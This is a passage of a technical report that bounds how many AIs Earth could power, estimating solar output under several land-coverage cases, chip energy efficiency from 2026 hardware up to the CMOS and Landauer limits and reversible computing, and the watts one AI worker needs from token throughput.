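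Durability is a bigger doubt. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a related cell, with perovskite above an organic layer, that converts 28.04% of light into electricity in steady operation. The cell kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. Binder's sunny site gets the equivalent of about 1,750 hours of full midday sun a year, so if the test used light of that strength, it covered a little over four months of sunlight there. The test also left out rain, hail and the daily cycle of heating and cooling. A one-year lifetime is a much easier target than the 25 years people expect of silicon, but these films have not yet reached it outdoors.

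The batteries have a similar problem. Their 55% efficiency relies on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would reduce the efficiency to about 50%, which would hardly change the total. A film that failed after four months would matter much more, because factories would have to replace it three times as often.

### Three cases to carry forward

The bounds later in the report use three headline levels of solar power: 60 TW, 6 PW and 28 PW. These are the panels' average output after losses from dust and heat, but before storage and transmission. The last column also subtracts storage and transmission losses, assuming Binder's batteries and a 1,000 km line. Neither column subtracts the power needed for cooling, which would take at least another tenth or so.

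| Case | Output before storage and transmission | Share of the 173 PW intercepted | Output after storage and transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 60 TW | 0.03% | 40 TW |
| All land | 6 PW | 3.5% | 4 PW |
| Most of Earth's surface | 28 PW | 16% | 19 PW |

The first case needs about 1.5 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Mongolia, and would supply three times the world's present primary energy use. Ordinary silicon panels could supply that much even if Binder's film never worked. Building it with his film would use about two-thirds of known caesium reserves and more than half of known iodine reserves.

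Covering all land with solar panels is physically possible, but it would leave no ground for farms, forests or towns. A society that kept its farmland and forests and put no panels on ice could generate at most about 2 PW of electricity, before storage and transmission losses.

Binder's panels could not supply the third case, Shulman's thousandfold increase in energy use, even if they covered the entire planet, oceans included. They would produce about 19 PW, and this case needs 28 PW. To reach that with the same allowance for dust and heat, panels would have to be 37% efficient everywhere, which is better than LONGi's record tandem cell. If they covered only 80% of the surface, they would have to be 46% efficient, slightly above the limit for two-layer cells in ordinary sunlight.

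## How many operations a joule can pay for

The leading AI chips of 2026 can perform up to about 10^13 eight-bit operations per joule. Conventional chip technology could probably improve on that about a hundredfold. A more basic limit, about 25,000 times higher again, comes from the heat that any computer must release when it erases information. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed even that limit. Expanding solar panels from 1% of land to most of Earth's surface would multiply the power by less than 500, so improving chip efficiency could increase the number of AIs more than adding panels could.

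### The chips of 2026

A chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power. Nvidia's newest AI chip is the Rubin GPU, a descendant of the graphics processors in games machines. The data sheet from Nvidia lists peak speeds of 35 × 10^15 operations per second at four bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at eight bits and 4 × 10^15 at sixteen, all without sparsity. It assumes 1,800 watts per chip in one of its comparisons, so at eight bits:

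17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 1,800 W = 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

The true figure may be lower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia has raised the chip's power rating to 2,300 watts to make it faster. At that power and the same speed, the chip would perform 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

Rival chips have similar efficiency. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement lists more than 10 × 10^15 operations per second at four bits, and half as many at eight, within 750 watts. AMD lists 40.3 × 10^15 operations per second at four bits for its MI455X, which went on sale in July 2026, but does not list its power draw. ServeTheHome reports that a rack of 72 MI455X chips draws more than 245 kW.

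Racks are a fairer basis for comparison than single chips, because an AI chip also needs ordinary processors, memory and network links. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 227 kW at its highest power setting. The chips account for 130 kW of that at 1,800 watts each, or 166 kW at 2,300 watts each.

| Hardware | Power | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip (2022) | 700 W | – | 2.8 | 1.4 |
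| Rubin chip, lower rating | 1.8 kW | 19 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| Rubin chip, higher rating | 2.3 kW | 15 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Maia 200 chip | 750 W | 13 | 6.7 | – |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 227 kW | 11 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Rack of 72 MI455X chips | 245 kW | 12 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Site with 40,000 Rubin chips | 100 MW | 14 | 7.0 | 1.6 |

The last three columns are in trillions (10^12) of operations per joule, at peak speed.

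The rack figures are more reliable than the site figures in the last row, which make the whole site look more efficient than a single rack even though it also has to power its cooling. The site figures come from Nvidia's product page, where Nvidia multiplies each chip's full speed by 40,000. But 40,000 chips fill 556 racks, which at 227 kW each would need 126 MW, more than the site supplies. Nvidia's software makes room for the extra chips by holding many of them below full power, so they can't all run at full speed at once.

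### Most of the recent gain came from shorter numbers

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent with that rate, since it implies growth of only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which does match 40% growth. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, an improvement of 32% a year, which is between the 29% and 40% rates.

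Recent efficiency gains depend heavily on precision. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency rose by 28–36% a year at eight bits but only 5–12% a year at sixteen. At sixteen bits, Rubin is hardly more efficient than Meta's MTIA chip, which achieved 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 2024. Moving work from eight bits on an H100 to four bits on Rubin would raise efficiency five- to sevenfold. The general improvement seen at sixteen bits accounts for a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. The remaining factor of about 4.4 comes from the change of precision and from circuits that Nvidia designed specially for short numbers.

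Epoch AI sees little or no room to represent numbers with fewer than four bits, so most further gains in operations per joule will have to come from transistors, wires and circuit design.

### What a single operation costs in a conventional chip

Nearly all present chips use CMOS, a technology that represents ones and zeros by charging and draining tiny electrical stores. Each time a conventional CMOS circuit drains one, the energy in it turns to heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far engineers could reduce that heat without abandoning the technology. They add up two costs for each four-bit operation:

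energy per operation = energy to switch transistors + energy to charge wires

A transistor is an electrical switch. The first energy requirement is the energy of one switch multiplied by the number of switches in an operation. Ho and colleagues take 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch from earlier physical estimates. If each switch used much less energy, random thermal motion would flip bits.

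They estimate the number of switches from a published circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which need at least 368 transistors. They reduce this to 300, because engineers can often save a few transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. Their lowest estimate is 30 switches, because typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle. Their highest is 3,000, which assumes that control circuitry multiplies the transistor count by ten and that every transistor switches.

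The H100 shows that a tenfold overhead is realistic. It has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each sixteen-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve sixteen-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare sixteen-bit multiplier needs.

The second cost comes from the wires that link the transistors. A wire holds charge in proportion to its capacitance, and the energy lost in charging and draining it rises with the square of the voltage:

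wire energy = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The highest capacitance is today's, which has barely changed since at least 2007. Thinner wires carry signals more slowly, and better insulation between the wires could reduce the capacitance by at most a factor of about four, so the lower figure, which assumes a tenfold reduction, is generous. The estimate for the shortest wires assumes transistors only 2.5 nm apart, compared with about 48 nm in current chips. An industry roadmap projects 38 nm by 2037.

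Voltage makes the most difference because the formula squares it. In theory, a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off. Ho and colleagues consider this unworkable in a large chip and set their minimum at 0.1 volts. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts.

### Why leakage drops out

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues first test an older figure of 10^-8 amperes per transistor. At 0.65 volts, leakage from the H100's 80 billion transistors would use 520 watts, most of the chip's power. Modern transistors can leak far less because the part that controls the current wraps around the channel that carries it. At 2 × 10^-13 amperes per transistor, leakage would use only 0.01 watts in total.

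An H100 running at the CMOS limit for four-bit operations would need about 0.2 watts for switching and wiring at 10^15 operations per second. Leakage of 0.01 watts would add 5%, so Ho and colleagues leave it out of their model. That is reasonable for low-leakage transistors, but fast processors often use leakier ones because they switch faster. Leakage also matters more at very low voltages, where circuits run slowly and leak for longer during each operation. One group they cite found that, because of this leakage, total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts.

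### From ranges to a central estimate

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, an operation uses about 5.2 × 10^-17 joules for switching and 5.5 × 10^-17 joules for wires. Together, these allow about 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is half that, 4.7 × 10^15, because they drew random values from all the ranges many times and averaged the results on the same logarithmic scale. In most draws, either switching or wiring uses a lot of energy, and the larger amount makes up most of the total. They also allowed for unknown links between the quantities, such as shorter wires going with lower voltages. The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction, which gives a plausible range of about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16.

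The paper mistakenly gives the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule. Those numbers follow from the table only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the main result, because the central estimate is above 3.6 × 10^15, the most it could have been without the squaring.

A more serious limitation is that the model includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer ones that fetch data from memory. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, by Ho and colleagues' own figures. At the CMOS limit, the same energy would power more than 23,000 four-bit operations. At that energy per bit, using all of Rubin's 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would already take 880 watts, though newer memory probably needs less. A chip could approach the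 limit only if it reused each number thousands of times or had memory that used much less energy.

Merging memory with the circuits that do arithmetic would save energy, but Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their definition of CMOS, along with analogue chips and chips that compute with light. The limit therefore applies only to the kind of chip that runs nearly every AI today.

### The headroom left in 2026

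Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100 at sixteen bits. A simple multiplier needs four times as many parts when the numbers have twice as many bits, so they divided 4.7 × 10^15 by sixteen to get 2.9 × 10^14. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. In their summary of the paper, they put the room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

| Precision | CMOS limit (FLOP per joule) | Rubin chip (FLOP per joule) | Headroom |
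|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 240–310 times |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 120–150 times |
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 130–170 times |

So the headroom has shrunk a little at sixteen bits, and Forethought's estimate of two orders of magnitude is still a fair summary. The headroom is widest at four bits because Rubin gains only a factor of two from eight bits to four, while the model allows a factor of four. Some of that difference may be out of reach, since the energy needed to move data grows in proportion to the number of bits, not its square.

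If efficiency kept improving by 30–40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate in roughly 14 to 22 years. Until then, electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At the CMOS limit, a year of the world's primary energy would power about 10^35 sixteen-bit operations, which they put at roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

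### Why Frank expects only a tenfold gain

Frank and Edwards (2023) are much less optimistic about conventional chips. In their talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, they estimated that such chips were only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limit. The industry roadmap projected about a twofold reduction in the energy of a logic signal, and perhaps another fourfold reduction was possible before thermal noise became a problem.

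A transistor works by raising and lowering an energy barrier. Heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier when it is raised. At room temperature, changing the control voltage by 0.06 volts changes the current by at most a factor of ten. Lowering the voltage to save energy therefore quickly shrinks the ratio of "on" current to "off" current. At 0.1 volts, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, the "on" current is at most 46 times the "off" current.

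Frank and Edwards count the energy of a whole logic signal, including the wires, the several transistors that the signal drives, and stray capacitance. This total is 30 to 40 times the energy in the transistors alone. Their roadmap figure is about 240 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules) per signal change, which falls to 40 at 0.245 volts. Ho and colleagues' middle values give only 0.36 attojoules for a switch and its wire, because they allow for much smaller transistors and shorter wires than any on the roadmap.

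The two estimates can be compared by assuming that each logic signal involves three transistors. Ho and colleagues' middle figure of 300 switches per operation then means about 100 signal changes. At 40 attojoules per change, a four-bit operation takes 4 × 10^-15 joules, so one joule supports 2.5 × 10^14 operations. This is 13 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency and close to Frank's tenfold estimate. The circuit with the fewest switches, 30 per operation, would make the gain ten times larger.

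Better circuit design could provide part of that extra gain. Frank and Edwards compared ASCI Red, the world's top-ranked supercomputer in 1997, with Frontier, which held that rank in 2022. Frontier was 41,570 times as efficient. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 200, and better system design accounted for the remaining factor of 208. A tenfold limit on device improvement therefore doesn't rule out a hundredfold gain for complete AI chips, but engineers would have to remove nearly all the overhead around the arithmetic. If they can't, the CMOS limit of 4.7 × 10^15 is about twenty times too high.

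In the same talk, Frank and Edwards estimate that a brain uses 29 femtojoules (29 × 10^-15 joules) each time a synapse, a connection between nerve cells, passes on a signal. They give 253 femtojoules for an eight-bit operation on an H100, although dividing the chip's power by its speed without sparsity gives 354. Rubin uses 103 to 131 femtojoules per operation. If one synapse signal does about as much work as one eight-bit operation, which is very uncertain, Rubin uses less than five times as much energy as the brain for the same work.

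### The least heat from erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, no matter how the computer is built. The argument relies only on the second law of thermodynamics.

Take a bit that might be 0 or 1, and reset it to 0. Before the reset it could be in either of two states, and afterwards only in one. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset reduces the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T they do so by absorbing heat:

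minimum heat = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Ho and colleagues write the formula correctly but give its value as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. This error doesn't change their result, because they take their switching energies from other estimates.

Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed per erasure. At 3 K, each erasure would release a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K, but a refrigerator would have to pump that heat out to the 300 K surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough work to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at 300 K.

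One joule therefore pays for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at room temperature. Forethought rounds this to 3 × 10^20 and converts it into operations. An eight-bit multiplication takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the computer loses at least eight. Adding a couple more for intermediate steps gives about ten erasures per operation:

3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

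That is about three million times Rubin's efficiency at eight bits.

### Why real circuits need far more

Allowing only two erasures for intermediate steps is very optimistic. By Ho and colleagues' scaling, an eight-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors. If every three transistors share one signal, the multiplier has around 400 internal signals, which a conventional circuit overwrites with each new calculation. Counting each signal as an erased bit would reduce the Landauer figure fortyfold.

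Reliability takes even more energy. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit is roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so there are about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for an error each second. Keeping errors to one a second requires about 46 kT per bit, or 1.9 × 10^-19 joules. This is 67 times the Landauer minimum and close to the middle of Ho and colleagues' range for one switch.

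At that energy, a circuit with 400 signals could perform about 1.3 × 10^16 eight-bit operations per joule if it lost all of the energy as heat. The CMOS limit at eight bits is only eleven times lower. Most of the apparent gap between CMOS and the Landauer limit therefore comes from noise margins and intermediate bits, which better transistors alone cannot remove.

Then there is speed. Landauer's minimum applies to a process that runs infinitely slowly. Moving a fixed charge through a resistance in less time takes a larger current and wastes more energy, while going slowly leaves more time for leakage. If a step lasts a time t, the waste has the form:

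energy lost = a ÷ t + b × t

The first term is resistance and the second is leakage. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so each device has a most efficient speed. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this balance to a future stacked AI chip and finds a best clock speed of 2.36 GHz. The result is specific to that design and its cooling, and a machine built to save energy regardless of speed could run much more slowly.

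### How reversible computing gets around the limit

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three input combinations, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate avoids this loss by also outputting enough of its input to reconstruct the rest. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes the aim as "to conserve energy in digital systems by conserving information".

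Saved intermediate results would soon fill the memory. The computer can free that memory without erasing it by copying the final answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original blank state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory in the meantime. Erasing the answer later still takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit, but the answer is usually tiny compared with the calculation that produced it.

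Keeping the information only removes the need to lose energy. The circuit must also recover the energy, which engineers do by "adiabatic" switching. A conventional circuit connects a wire suddenly to a fixed voltage and loses half of CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Raising the voltage gradually keeps the current small. For a wire of resistance R and a ramp lasting time t, much longer than RC, the loss is about:

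CV² × (RC ÷ t)

Making the ramp ten times longer reduces the loss tenfold. The circuit then returns the charge to the power supply, so the same energy passes back and forth between them. Frank's group at Sandia designed a supply that loses only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle in simulations with a simple load.

Frank and Edwards simulated how much this might save in each signal change:

| Design | Energy per signal change | Gain over the roadmap |
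|---|---|---|
| Conventional, roadmap voltage | 240 aJ | – |
| Conventional, 0.245 V | 40 aJ | 6 times |
| Conventional, lowest-energy voltage | 9.8 aJ | 25 times |
| Adiabatic, 0.245 V | 0.099 aJ | 2,400 times |

The third design runs at a voltage so low that thermal noise would threaten its reliability. The adiabatic design has a larger margin against noise and still loses about 1/400 as much energy as a conventional circuit at the same voltage. It loses about 34 times kT ln 2, less than the energy needed to hold a bit reliably, because it recovers most of the energy it stores.

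This approach requires a great deal of hardware. The comparison assumes that each piece of silicon uses only 0.01 watts, so it would take at least 180,000 of them to consume as much power as one Rubin chip. Making them would also take energy and material. The approach makes little sense at present, because chips are scarcer than power, but it might suit a civilisation that was already using all its sunlight and could still manufacture more chips.

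Frank and Edwards also leave out one source of leakage and the extra gates and steps that reversible programs need. If their 400-fold gain carried over in full, the earlier estimate of 2.5 × 10^14 four-bit operations per joule would rise to 10^17, twenty times Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit. The leakage and the extra gates and steps could cancel much of that gain, and nobody has yet measured their effect in a complete AI processor.

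### What the first test chips achieved

The theory behind chips that reuse energy dates to the 1960s, and Frank's first test systems at MIT date to the 1990s, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Recent progress comes mainly from Vaire Computing, a London start-up. In May 2025, Fortune reported that, based on Vaire's early results, its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025).

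Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has its pendulum-like power supply on the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a set of capacitors, which only store charge, and 1.41 for an adder circuit. The chip ran at 500 MHz, and Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz. If the factor is the ratio of energy used without recovery to energy used with it, the capacitors used 44% less energy and the adder 29% less. These savings are consistent with the 30% reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* and the earlier claim of about half.

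A factor of 1.41 is much smaller than the gains in Frank and Edwards's simulations, and ordinary AI chips improve by about that much in one year. But Ice River tested the power supply more than the computing. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that its second chip would concentrate on the logic. Vaire also used an old 22 nm process, while Maia 200 uses a 3 nm one.

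FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical gains of up to 4,000 times. As of September 2026, the latest news on Vaire's website was press coverage and an award, with no measurements from a second chip. The experiments so far show that a chip can recover more energy than its recovery system uses, but they don't yet give reason to expect a hundredfold saving in AI.

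### Three efficiencies to carry forward

The bounds in later sections use three levels of efficiency, in operations per joule:

| Case | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of 2026 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| CMOS limit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^19 |

The eight-bit column is the main one because Forethought's Landauer conversion assumes eight bits. The other Landauer figures use a number of erasures proportional to the number of bits. The rack figures exclude cooling, which also uses power.

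The 2026 case describes hardware that companies can buy. The CMOS limit is an engineering bound. It could be off by a factor of five in either direction under Ho and colleagues' assumptions, and is perhaps twenty times too high under Frank's. The Landauer limit is a physical bound on computers that erase about ten bits per operation. Conventional circuits could not get near it, but reversible circuits could in principle exceed it because they can erase fewer bits.

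## How much power and compute one AI needs

On 2025 hardware, an AI doing one person's work around the clock probably needed about 300 watts, fifteen times as much as a human brain uses. That estimate could be more than ten times too high or too low. Simulating a particular brain in detail would take hundreds to billions of times more power. The power each AI needs is the most uncertain term in the formula.

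### Starting from the brain

A human brain runs on 20 watts, but we can't infer from that how much computing a machine would need to match it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the amount.

The mechanistic method counts the signals that pass between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal:

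low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Two tenfold uncertainties and one hundredfold uncertainty multiply to give a 10,000-fold range. Most of the disagreement is about the last factor. One operation is enough if a synapse only adds a number to a running total, but a hundred may be too few if signal timing and the receiving cell's chemistry matter. Carlsmith argued that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not raise the range much.

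The functional method estimates the computation needed to match a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations per second. The scaling is the method's weak point because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. AI Impacts quotes a similar judgement from K. Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI tasks with narrow brain tasks in 2019 and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

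The limit method uses Landauer's minimum. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. The communication method compares the traffic between nerve cells with the traffic inside computers, but Carlsmith did not get a firm number from it.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The first figure is a judgement about what would be sufficient with the right software, which might be very hard to write, though it is often quoted as the brain's computing speed. At the 6 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per joule of a 2026 rack, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 170 watts. The mechanistic range would take between 2 watts and 17 kilowatts.

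### Measuring AIs by the text they produce

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The power that one AI needs is therefore:

watts per AI = joules per token × tokens per second

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token. Each parameter takes two FLOP, so a token needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could handle somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and the median of the two estimates combined is 19 trillion.

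The number of AI workers that OpenAI could have run depends on how many tokens one person's work takes. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That reduces the number of workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million.

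Combining both approaches, Epoch AI arrives at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These work eight-hour days, so they do as much as 2.3 million AIs that never stop. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW for the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or 1.5 kW each with cooling, so:

480,000 × 1,500 W = 720 MW

720 MW ÷ 2.3 million AIs ≈ 310 W per AI

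Dividing the same power by 19 trillion tokens a day gives about 3.3 joules per token, and each AI produces about 94 tokens a second. The confidence interval for the number of workers gives a range of 7 watts to 5.4 kilowatts per AI, which would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the power.

OpenAI's chips could have performed about 8 × 10^25 eight-bit operations a day at full speed, so a realistic total of 10^25 is 12% of the peak. Each AI performed about 5 × 10^13 operations a second but occupied chips rated for 4 × 10^14. The larger number belongs in the formula when the chip efficiency is a peak figure.

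Epoch AI also divides the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, which gives about 100,000 workers, and describes this as around 500 times fewer than its own estimate. But seven million is only about 70 times more than 100,000. Part of that difference arises because the 100,000 brains run continuously, while the seven million workers have eight-hour days. If both worked continuously, the gap would be about twentyfold.

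*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes each worker uses 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, which is almost the same as Epoch's average. One of its three methods divides the $90 billion that leading AI providers earn in a year by the price of those tokens. That measures how much work customers pay for, which can be well below what the hardware could do. The estimate comes from a personal blog post, so it carries less weight.

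These figures apply only to tasks that AI can do. When Epoch AI made its estimate, people could do many tasks that AI couldn't, however much computing it used. A complete substitute for a person might need more tokens per hour of work, or a larger model.

### Why moving data limits text generation

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 chips. The rack can perform 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second and read 5.76 × 10^14 bytes a second from its memory.

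Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. At four bits each, these take up 16 gigabytes. If the rack served one user, producing a token would involve:

reading the weights: 16 × 10^9 ÷ 5.76 × 10^14 = 28 microseconds

doing the arithmetic: 64 × 10^9 ÷ 7.2 × 10^17 = 0.09 microseconds

The arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. The model can't produce a user's next thousand tokens in parallel, because each token depends on the one before. But it can read a prompt in parallel, so arithmetic limits how fast it processes input, while data movement limits how fast it produces output.

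Providers get around this by serving many users together, called batching. The rack reads all 500 gigabytes of weights once, in about 0.87 milliseconds, and uses them to produce each user's next token. Epoch AI calculates that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data at about 870 simultaneous users.

Batching works less well for long conversations, because each user also has a separate store of intermediate results, the "KV cache", which the chips must reread for every token. Long contexts also add arithmetic. At 25,000 tokens of context, the point where further batching stops helping falls from 870 users to 130. Memory can also fill up before arithmetic or data movement reaches its limit, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 33 kilobytes per token, but a session with a million tokens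 of context would still take 33 gigabytes, so one rack could hold fewer than 400 such sessions.

Peak operations per joule overstates the efficiency of chips in practice. Epoch AI's theoretical model overestimated speed fivefold on average when compared with real experiments. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

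### Energy per token on newer racks

After those corrections, Epoch AI estimates what the 48,000 Blackwell racks (GB200s and the slightly newer GB300s) sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The investor presentation *AI Infrastructure & Datacenter*, a weaker source, says a GB200 rack draws about 120 kW. If every rack draws that much, the total is 5.8 GW before cooling.

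Each figure in the table is this power divided by the output at a given prompt length, then multiplied by one of three working speeds. The slowest is the speed of human thought, 8.3 tokens a second. The other two are the low and high ends of GPT-5's range on METR's tasks.

| Tokens of input per 1,000 of output | Total output, tokens per second | Joules per output token | At 8.3 tokens/s | At 28 tokens/s | At 280 tokens/s |
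|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.3 | 2.4 W | 8 W | 80 W |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.0 | 8 W | 27 W | 270 W |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 12 | 96 W | 320 W | 3.2 kW |

The middle row is typical of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, at least when they write software. It gives 8 to 270 watts, somewhat below the 310 watts for OpenAI in 2025. Newer hardware explains part of the difference. Epoch also thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's leading model when Epoch compared them. GPT-5's token counts may be too low for Kimi, since a weaker model can need more attempts.

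The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents because it assumes that the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens afresh for each answer. Most of an agent's input is its own history, which the system has already processed and stored in a cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built from coding sessions in which more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. The rack must still keep the cache in memory and read it, but it avoids most of the work of rebuilding it for each answer.

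Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many AI agents a megawatt can support. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions on real hardware and adds simultaneous agents until any more would slow them below a set speed. Dividing a million watts by the number of agents per megawatt gives watts per agent. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second.

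The power figure covers only the AI chips and their memory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A whole Rubin rack draws 40–75% more power than its AI chips alone, and cooling takes additional power. The benchmark also replaces the agents' tool use, such as running the code they write, with a pause of about a second, so the figure excludes the energy those tools would use.

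The results still show how poorly peak speed predicts useful work. Nvidia reports that its GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips, although peak operations per joule had risen only about threefold, even counting the switch from eight bits to four. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claims that the next-generation Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the GB300's agent output per megawatt, but peak four-bit operations per joule rose by only about a fifth, and memory speed by a factor of 2.75. The rest of the gain must come from software, the links between chips, and probably the choice to compare the racks at a speed where the older one could serve few users.

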